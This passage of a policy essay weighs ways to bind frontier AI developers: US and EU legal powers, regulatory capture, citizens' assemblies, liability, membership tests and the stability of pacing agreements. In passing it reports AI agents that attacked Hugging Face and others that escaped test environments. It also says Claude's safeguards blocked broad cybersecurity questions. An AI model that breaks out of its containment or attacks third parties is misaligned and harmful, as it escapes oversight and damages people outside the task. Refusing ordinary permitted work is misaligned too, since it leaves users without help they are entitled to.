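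The government's strongest power would apply only in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if he found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause, in one of several listed ways, death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion of damage. The Secretary could issue a first order before making a full finding, and it would usually lapse within 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it if the danger continued. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeyed wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

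The prison terms may matter more than the fines, because a manager cannot treat prison as a business expense. A full year of fines at the maximum rate would cost $3.65 billion, which a company might well pay if it thought it was about to pull far ahead of its rivals. Karpf notes that Anthropic has described its potential market as worth $30 trillion.

None of this is a pacing agreement. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and every leading developer could pass it while racing as fast as before. A law on pace would need a different kind of rule. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. For instance, companies could be required to use all their computing power to run existing models, leaving none to train new ones. The AI Futures Project believes the US government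 could already require pacing with little preparation, but one reader replied that no law allows it. The June export-control order suggests that the government can sometimes find a way to stop a particular model. Limiting how every company uses its computers would be a much bigger step, and a company could challenge it in court.

OpenAI supports compulsory independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that her version would add disclosure and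 audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. It would also let states keep AI laws stricter than the federal one, whereas the original would override many of them. If the bill does not pass before Congress's term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has a law of this kind. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold.

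These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can also order a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. Losing a market of about 450 million people might well cost more, so the power to order a model's withdrawal works somewhat like FINRA's power to expel a broker.

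However, it works only on companies that want to sell in Europe. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could keep a dangerous model away from European customers, but it would have much more trouble stopping an American company from using that model in California to build the next one. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would reach further because they cover development and internal use.

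### Whether governments can do the job

A government may have the authority to bind developers but not know what to require of them. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges considerable disagreement about how to measure the risks of frontier AI, when they will arise and what to do about them. If a legislature wrote today's tests into law, they could be useless within a year. Fathom proposes that the law set only the goal and let competing verifiers improve their methods as the technology changes. The government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved inadequate.

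This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, officials would have to decide whether each verifier's methods were good enough, which would take considerable expertise. Each developer would also choose its own verifier, so a lenient one might attract more business. The threat of losing its licence should discourage leniency, but a verifier may not face that threat until a model has failed, and the bill protects licensed verifiers from most lawsuits. Still, FINRA's example suggests that expertise and authority can come from different sources. The industry could pay for the specialists and the state could make their findings binding, so a developers' body would still have a substantial role.

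The slowness of governments is a harder problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In four years, he wrote, AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later.

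The FRONTIER Act would be faster, but perhaps not fast enough. If it became law in January 2027, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers. The largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so they might not have to hire one until the middle of 2028. Amodei warned of agents taking over the internet some time in 2027. The emergency powers, however, have no such waiting period.

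Governments can also move quickly when they use powers they already have, as the June order showed. Anthropic and OpenAI both complained that the government's interventions that summer were excessive. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own procedure, with written reasons, time limits and court review. These limits might be one of the bill's main attractions for the companies. The danger of the voluntary standards that Amodei wants in the meantime is that legislators may decide they are enough.

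It is also unclear whether the US government wants to bind developers. In June it set up a clearing house for software flaws that AI companies could choose whether to join. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner thought a purely voluntary arrangement would put banks and national security at risk, while Bessent defended it as a good balance. Bessent had helped draft the Treasury plan by July, but in September he warned Congress against letting the large developers capture their regulator, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The White House Accord is also voluntary. Its signatories "will aim to have" a board committee review their compliance, according to a White House statement that CNA quoted in December, and the accord gives no one the power to fine a company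 that fails to do so.

The November elections may change this. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill, and President Trump could veto any bill that passed. A law that binds developers will therefore probably need Republican votes, so it is a problem for Trahan that Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes.

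## The case against giving developers such a body

Some critics would object to such a body even if developers could form it and Congress gave its rulings the force of law. They expect it to misuse its power or doubt that anyone needs it. Instead, some want fewer rules, some want officials or ordinary citizens to write them, and Mark Zuckerberg wants each company to answer for its own products.

### Rules that keep competitors out

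Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation themselves, whereas many people had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. Industries seek it because only a government can tax people or forbid a competitor to trade. Stigler thought an industry would often prefer help keeping out new firms to a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would claim a share of it.

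The small number of frontier developers might help them cooperate, but it would also help them lobby. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $5 a year each and brings five companies $80 million each. The customers lose $500 million and the companies gain only $400 million, but no customer will spend a week fighting over $5, while each company can afford a team of lobbyists.

A rule can keep out competitors even if nobody intends it to. If certifying a model costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on certification, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue spends half. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complicated certification process would require.

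Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, he described the leading companies' plans as a cartel and cited two precedents. In 1975 the SEC gave official status to three credit rating agencies without publishing criteria for a fourth to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers sought a broad exemption from competition law, arguing that cars were so complex and critical to safety that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

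The history of the rating agencies is a little more complicated than Gomez suggests, because the SEC did approve other agencies in those years, but they disappeared through mergers. In 2006 Congress created an open application procedure and several more agencies qualified, yet the same three still issue the great majority of ratings. Publishing the criteria may therefore be necessary to let competitors in, but it is not enough.

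Gomez has an interest of his own, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises, but he doesn't oppose regulation. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that he wants the public and governments to find the solutions, consulting industry and coordinating across countries.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, made a similar accusation in September. According to the Indian Express, he said that in his personal opinion, companies asking for both regulation and an exemption from competition law want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

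The American Conservative argues that slowing down would be profitable, because the leading companies could spend less on training without fear that a rival would overtake them. It compares Amodei's embedded evaluators to the published freight rates that American railways once lobbied for. The railways had agreed to keep prices high but kept cheating by giving customers secret rebates, and published rates made the cheating visible. The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't show what the AI companies intend, because competitors need a way to catch cheats whether they have agreed to fix prices or to make their products safer.

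The magazine also suspects that the real target is open-weight models, which are often cheap and often Chinese. It notes that Hugging Face used one of them, GLM, to analyse the July attack because Claude's safeguards blocked broad questions about cybersecurity. A rule that drove such models off the market could remove a useful defence as well as reduce competition.

Hassabis's proposal tries to meet these objections. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* describes its exemption for weaker models, which would spare start-ups these costs at first, but they would lose it just as their models became good enough to threaten the leaders. His proposed board would have an independent majority and open-source members, so the large companies could not pass a rule by themselves. The open-source members could not block a rule alone, however, and much would depend on who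 chose them. FINRA reserves some board seats for small brokers, who elect the people to fill them. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic chose the open-source members, Gomez would probably not be reassured.

Aditya Sinha argues in The New Indian Express that the capture story is flawed, because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March and companies do not usually capture a government that is punishing them. He also reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business stopped the plan for a federally backed body in August by telephoning the president and telling him it would entrench the three leading developers. If so, large companies used their influence to prevent regulation, which should also concern anyone worried about capture.

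A company's profit from a rule also doesn't prove that the rule is useless. The American Conservative uses the economists' phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", which comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down their legal competitors on those days. Whether the Baptists were right about alcohol didn't depend on the bootleggers' profits.

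### How to tell a safety rule from a barrier to entry

Stigler faced this problem when he studied the limits that American states set on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s. The limits could protect roads from damage and railways from competition. Stigler compared the states and found that both aims partly explained the limits. They were stricter where the roads were worse, as one would expect if legislators cared about roads, but also where trucks competed more closely with railways and where farmers, who wanted heavier trucks, owned fewer trucks.

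Researchers could study a developers' body in the same way, by having outside testers assess models without knowing who made them and comparing the results with the body's decisions. If the body had approved its founders' models but rejected equally safe ones from start-ups, it would be protecting its founders.

It would also help to know how much a rule burdens the companies that wrote it. A rule that every founding company already follows can only burden others. Karpf makes this complaint about Amodei, who wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. This is suspicious but not conclusive, because a careful company would also recommend its own precautions. If a founding company delayed a profitable model because it failed a test, that would be much better evidence that the rule was about safety.

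Open-weight models are the hardest case. If the body required every developer to be able to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous, no open-weight developer could comply, because nobody can recall parameters that people have already downloaded. The rule would remove a whole class of competitors. It might still be justified, since users can also strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, but the body would need to show that the model gives an attacker substantially more help than tools that are already public. Without this evidence, the body should choose a narrower rule.

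Even a sincere pacing agreement would cut the companies' training costs, so higher profits wouldn't show that an agreement was insincere. A fall in harmful incidents would be more informative. Catastrophes are too rare to reveal a trend, so researchers would have to rely on smaller failures, such as AI agents escaping from test environments.

### Companies that judge themselves

According to the capture argument, the rules will be too strict for outsiders, while Karpf mainly worries that they will be too lenient for members. A body could have both faults if it required expensive precautions that its members already took but nothing that would slow them down.

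Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere but expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, because its commercial ambitions come first. He thinks the same pressure would weaken embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, he writes, and competitors offer its best engineers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills who sits at the next desk but earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the evaluators earn as much as the engineers, the money will have to come from people who have invested heavily in the company.

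The American Conservative adds that METR, although it says it takes no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of Open Philanthropy works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, who is Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Most firms would be reluctant to risk losing a client that pays them $200 million a year.

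Karpf draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing. After the collapse, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and set up a board under the SEC to inspect auditors. But Congress left auditing to private firms, and companies still pay for their own audits.

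A developers' body could reduce the conflict in a similar way. It could charge every member a fee, hire the evaluators itself, and assign them to companies that had no say in choosing or dismissing them. Rivalry might also help, since OpenAI and Anthropic would each be glad to see evaluators catch the other breaking a rule. But each would know that it would be evaluated too, and the members might quietly agree to keep the evaluations lenient.

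Karpf is less fair when he says Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei has asked for laws that would bind his own company. Karpf proposes tougher public enforcement. He cites Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

### A citizens' assembly

Even if enforcement were strict and independent, someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks the public should. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), which she wrote with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, describes two races, one inside the other. American companies say they can't slow down because China would win, and the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other would take advantage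 of a pause.

Landemore and Tang regard both races as stag hunts, so they think the players need reassurance more than coercion. To be reassured, all sides need verification of what each company is doing, from a source they trust. Evaluators can do the verifying, but if the companies hire them and also define the thresholds for unacceptable risk, a rival company has little reason to trust the result, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly to set the pace. It would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI developers and national governments.

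Organisers usually choose such an assembly by lottery and adjust the draw so that the members resemble the wider population. Tang describes one that Taiwan held in 2024 on fraudulent online advertisements made with AI. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random telephone numbers and selected 447 people who together statistically matched the population. They met online in groups of about ten, while AI software summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet members to speak. A proposal went forward only if everyone in the group could live with it. Tang notes that this rule stopped the most drastic proposals, and it might well stop a proposal for a long pause in AI development too.

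Choosing an assembly for the whole world would be much harder. Landemore had suggested in August, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, that a global assembly could be the last of three stages. First, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months. In the second stage, people would debate the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to the global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations. The global assembly could approve, amend or replace the draft.

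The first stage would depend heavily on the companies the assembly is supposed to check. Landemore concedes that the chatbots' users may not represent humanity, and that the models summarising their answers have their own values. She argues that many respected constitutions also began by excluding people, and the later stages could correct the mistakes.

The constitution would have no court to enforce it. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which has gained influence over decades. She suggests those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and chip supplies, but other countries would have to agree to withhold them.

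Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a smaller assembly with a clearer penalty. A hundred randomly chosen Americans would study AI for three months and then select three constitutions, documents that describe how a model should behave. Only companies that trained their models on one of the three could win federal contracts. This could give the public influence over how models behave, but it wouldn't limit how fast companies develop them.

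In 1976, people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for splicing DNA. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts how the city appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, they allowed the research under safeguards much like those scientists had already recommended. Biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge, partly because they knew the rules. So ordinary people can reach a sensible decision about a frightening technology. However, Cambridge could enforce its rules on a laboratory inside the city, and a global assembly would have no such power over a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

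An assembly would also be badly suited to some of the work. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that citizens can develop good norms about safety and responsibility but usually lack the knowledge to diagnose a technical failure. Giving them the details might be dangerous, and an emergency may leave no time to deliberate. Citizens could decide how much risk to accept, while specialists measured the risk and officials responded to emergencies.

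The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* makes a more basic objection to Landemore's wider work, arguing that her proposal to replace elected politicians with citizens chosen by lottery would be undemocratic. Voters can remove a politician who decides badly, but they have no such power over someone who was picked at random and goes home when the assembly ends. It's also unclear whether people want an assembly to decide. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set limits on AI. That finding fits Hassabis's independent board at least as well as Landemore's assembly.

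A developers' body could give the public a say in its decisions without giving it full control. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments accept the companies' offer to develop common standards, provided that governments and civil society groups take part and the standards are enforceable.

### Each company answering for its own products

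Zuckerberg thinks the companies can act without any common body. "Every lab has the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace required," he wrote in a September post quoted in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (Associated Press, 2026). *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) summarises his argument that people won't use agents that disobey them and that a company whose models cause harm will have to pay for it. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports his prediction that any company that neglects alignment will fall behind.

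If he is right, each company benefits from being careful whatever the others do, so the companies are in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. His example is Meta, which held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, without asking anyone else to wait. This is better evidence of restraint than an offer to slow down if others do, because Meta actually accepted a delay. His approach also creates no cartel. He supports outside evaluators and wants a larger and more varied group of them, which would make the industry less dependent on METR.

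Zuckerberg also says that Meta has committed most of its computing power to products that serve people, and that other companies could do the same instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. But nobody could penalise Meta for abandoning this commitment, and Meta is large enough to do a great deal of research with the rest of its computing power.

The July break-in is a difficult case for his argument about customers. As Sinha points out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a third party, and customers who are happy with their own agents have little reason to leave over harm to someone else. Liability is supposed to deal with such harm, and David Sacks, the former White House adviser, argues that it already does. He also argues that the leading companies need no permission to slow down.

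Meta's experience shows that liability can put heavy pressure on any company, but slowly. Thomas reports that, weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. By then, children had been using the products for years.

Liability works even less well for the largest risks. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is $5 billion. Compulsory insurance might cover some of the difference, although Sinha doubts that anyone could insure against a catastrophe whose probability is estimated from a survey of opinions.

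Liability also comes too late for models that companies use only internally, since nobody can sue for damages until a model has hurt someone.

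## Who must belong, and what outsiders can do to an agreement

A developers' body would need a written test for which companies count as frontier developers, and any test would exclude some companies. Supporters and critics of such a body both use the term as if everyone knew which companies it covered. The choice of test matters most for a pacing agreement, because a company that narrowly failed the test could keep racing without breaking a promise.

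### Four membership tests

Legislators have mostly set thresholds by training compute, the number of calculations it takes to train a model. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, but a company can estimate it before training begins. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that any useful threshold has to compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

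A fixed compute threshold soon covers companies that its drafters did not have in mind. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that, as of February 2025, no known model had used 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several American bills. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the compute behind frontier models doubles about every six months, so it grows 16-fold in two years. A threshold that no company has reached can therefore cover companies well behind the leaders a few years later. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that some of these will be small firms that may be unable to comply.

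A compute threshold can also miss a powerful model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that reasoned at length before answering. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. They also ask whether a failed training run counts, and whether the rule still applies to a successor if a large model discovers how to train it with far less compute. If it doesn't, a company engaged in recursive self-improvement could fall outside an agreement just as its models became more dangerous.

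Some of the relevant compute may belong to another company. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models, but a company that distils a rival's model usually doesn't know how much compute the rival used.

A membership test based on measured capability adjusts automatically as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise draws the line a year behind the best. By this test the leading Chinese open-weight developers are frontier developers, since they trail by less than a year. The Forum does not list them as members, but it also requires members to publish safety guidelines, have a review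 process that can delay a release, and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

However, someone has to run the capability tests. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing centre, write a capability-based definition. But even a good tester can measure only the models it has access to, and a company may withhold its best one.

Other rules set thresholds based on a company's finances. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, reserves its stricter duties for developers that have passed 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to satisfy opponents. This change exempted a company earning $300 million from the stricter duties, although the company was no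 safer than before. Revenue measures whether a company can afford to comply, but a laboratory with billions from investors and no product has no revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using annual spending on AI research or compute instead, which would include that laboratory.

The simplest way to choose members is to invite them. The White House did this in August 2026 with its voluntary framework for vetting models before release. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Nolan (2026) described smaller developers' unhappiness with this in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A company that isn't invited has no published criterion to appeal to.

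The table applies each test separately to five kinds of company, using California's figures for compute and revenue.

| | Compute above 10²⁶ | Within a year of the best model | Revenue above $500 million | Invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American developer | In | In | In | Usually in |
| Rich laboratory with no product | In, if it trains large models | In, if it lets anyone test them | Out | Depends on its contacts |
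| Open-weight developer four months behind | Out, if it trained cheaply | In | Often out | Rarely in |
| Start-up that adapts an open-weight model | Depends on whether the original training counts | In, if the result is good enough | Out | Usually out |
| Chip maker with no frontier model | Out | Out | In, if large | Sometimes in |

For a pacing agreement, the best membership test would probably combine spending and capability. Spending identifies the companies that can afford to advance the frontier, and a capability threshold would catch a company that reached it on a small budget.

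SAFA's membership rules are still undecided. According to 李, SAFA would set benchmarks to decide which models need assessment, so Meta's models could qualify for assessment later even if Meta stays out of the first round. But SAFA could not make Meta hand them over.

### Chip makers, cloud providers and open-weight models

A chip maker can be useful to an agreement even if it doesn't train models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments give developers access to the newest chips only if they submit to oversight. An expelled developer would then lose access to chips it could not easily replace, a penalty that a private body lacks the power to impose.

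Nvidia would be a reluctant enforcer, though, because it sells chips to all the competing developers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that AI safety is an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves, according to ETV Bharat. If a chip maker could vote on the pace of AI development, its decision would also affect its own sales. It would be better for the agreement to bind suppliers without giving them a say in how strict it is.

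Cloud providers can see who is renting enough computers to train a large model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set reporting duties for providers with clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and very fast internal connections. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Reports from cloud providers could therefore reveal an outsider's training run while it was still going on, unless the outsider owned its data centres. Amazon and Microsoft would also have a conflict of interest in reporting, because both build their own models and rent computers to competitors.

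If an open-weight developer outside the agreement overtakes the members, everyone gets its model, including the members. Its lead is therefore worth less than that of an outsider with a closed model, which can keep its advantage. But the members' restraint has then only delayed the capability they were worried about, so an open-weight developer has to join before it publishes a dangerous model.

Many large companies want to keep open-weight models free of new restrictions. Park (2026) reports in *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn’t Show* that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others asked the White House in July to protect open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be founders of SAFA, did not sign, and SAFA would have to win over several companies that did.

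Firms that fine-tune models, training someone else's model a little further for a particular purpose, are too numerous to enrol. Most only want a better customer service assistant and have no effect on the pace of development. California has tried two ways of picking out the exceptions. Its vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, gave fine-tuning a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the California State Assembly. SB 53 instead adds the compute used for later modifications to that used for the original training. Depending on how officials read that rule, a start-up might become a frontier developer by making a small change to a very large model. A separate threshold seems better suited to a developers' body, which needs to find the few firms that add a great deal of capability.

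### Who has signed so far

Six earlier or planned arrangements show which companies tend to join. In 2023 the Biden administration negotiated voluntary safety commitments with seven companies, and eight more joined that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, and others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

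The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. This gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed all of it.

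| Company | White House 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul 2024 | EU code | White House Accord 2026 | SAFA (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founders |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused | Yes | No |
| xAI (SpaceX) | No | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Joined later | No | Yes | No |
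| Cohere (Canada) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral (France) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Zhipu, now Z.ai (China) | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot (China) | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Only the three companies behind SAFA appear in every column. Meta has signed several unenforceable promises, but it refused the EU code. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU’s AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, who said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta did sign the White House Accord, which leaves each company to arrange its own controls and audits. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Zuckerberg wrote the draft and Huang gathered support for it. Companies seem readier to join an arrangement when they have written its terms, which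 is a bad sign for SAFA's chances of recruiting Meta.

xAI signed only the EU code's safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It called the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. A developers' body could learn from this and keep its safety rules separate from everything else, so that a company with a complaint about copyright would still have no reason to stay out. The danger is that members would decline whichever safety rules cost them most.

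Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* noted that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where others signed the Accord, but neither company signed. Their absence from the Accord matters more for the supply of computers than for the lead in AI.

Chinese developers are absent most often. Zhipu signed at Seoul and a few others followed, but the first list of signatories to the EU code included no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed. The Forum and SAFA are American initiatives, and the White House chose whom to invite, so their absence there is unsurprising. The EU code, however, was open to any company selling a general-purpose model in Europe. Chinese developers may have seen little benefit in signing, and it is unclear who could commit them as a group.

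### Why a partial agreement can be stable

Arrangements with many members have so far demanded little that anyone could enforce. Barrett, an economist, gives a general reason to expect this in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). He studied environmental treaties, which no court can force a country to join. Such a treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. To isolate the problem of membership, one version of his model assumes that every member keeps its word.

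Suppose there are six developers. Each one that restrains itself loses 2.5, perhaps in sales, and gives each of the six a benefit of 1 by making an accident less likely. If *k* developers restrain themselves, each of them gets *k* − 2.5 and each of the others gets *k*.

| Developers holding back | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
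| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | – | 21 |

Two developers would each lose 0.5 by holding back together, so they would not do it, but three would each gain 0.5. If one of the three left, the other two would stop holding back, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. None would leave, so a coalition of three is stable.

A fourth developer would get 1.5 as a member. If it left, the remaining three would still find restraint worthwhile and it would get 3, so it would leave or never join. The three members then get 0.5 each, and the three outsiders get 3 each. If all six joined, each would get 3.5, more than anyone gets under the three-member agreement.

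The six could prevent this by agreeing to abandon restraint as soon as anyone left, if people believed the threat. But once a member had left, the other five would get 2.5 each by continuing restraint and nothing by abandoning it. Barrett assumes that the parties can always renegotiate, so a threat that would hurt everyone carrying it out isn't credible.

His most discouraging result is that full membership is harder to sustain when an agreement would achieve more. If restraint cost 5.5 instead of 2.5, it would be worthwhile only when all six took part, so all six would join, but each would gain only 0.5.

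### When one outsider can take the lead

In Barrett's analysis, outsiders benefit from the members' restraint without making the members worse off. The result is very different for AI, because an outsider might use the members' pause to build far more capable models and take their customers, or to gain an irreversible lead.

Suppose each member loses 3 whenever at least one developer keeps racing outside the agreement. Members of a five-developer coalition would then get 2.5 − 3, or −0.5 each, and members of a three-developer coalition would get −2.5 each, so no partial coalition is worth having. All six together would still get 3.5 each, which leaves only two possibilities, an agreement that includes everyone or no agreement.

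The same change makes the threat to abandon restraint credible, because five members would now prefer racing to continuing without the sixth. A developer that left openly would get 0 instead of 3.5. An agreement among all six would therefore be more stable than in Barrett's model, provided the others noticed a departure quickly. If a company could train in secret for six months first, the lead might be worth much more to it than 3.5. The agreement's survival would then depend on how quickly the others could verify compliance. Anthropic's offer to slow down only if its rivals verifiably do so makes sense under these conditions.

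Barrett treats countries as identical, though he acknowledges that they are not. AI developers also differ from one another. A developer three years behind could stay out without worrying the others, but an agreement would probably fail without OpenAI. An agreement needs the companies that could take the lead while it is in force, and the number of members is a poor guide to whether it includes them.

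Members may be able to penalize outsiders for not joining. Barrett credits trade sanctions with deterring free riders under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer. In the original six-developer example, an outsider always does 1.5 better by staying out than by joining, so any penalty above 1.5 would bring everybody in. For AI developers, the penalty might be losing access to new chips or losing a certificate that customers demand.

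Companies also have an option that countries lack. Barrett notes that where cooperation among firms is legal, they can write it into a contract that a court can enforce. Developers could agree to pay a large penalty for leaving early, if competition law allowed the agreement. But the contract would not bind a company that never signed it.

### How far behind the outsiders are

The best measurements of the gap cover open-weight models, many of them Chinese. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months.

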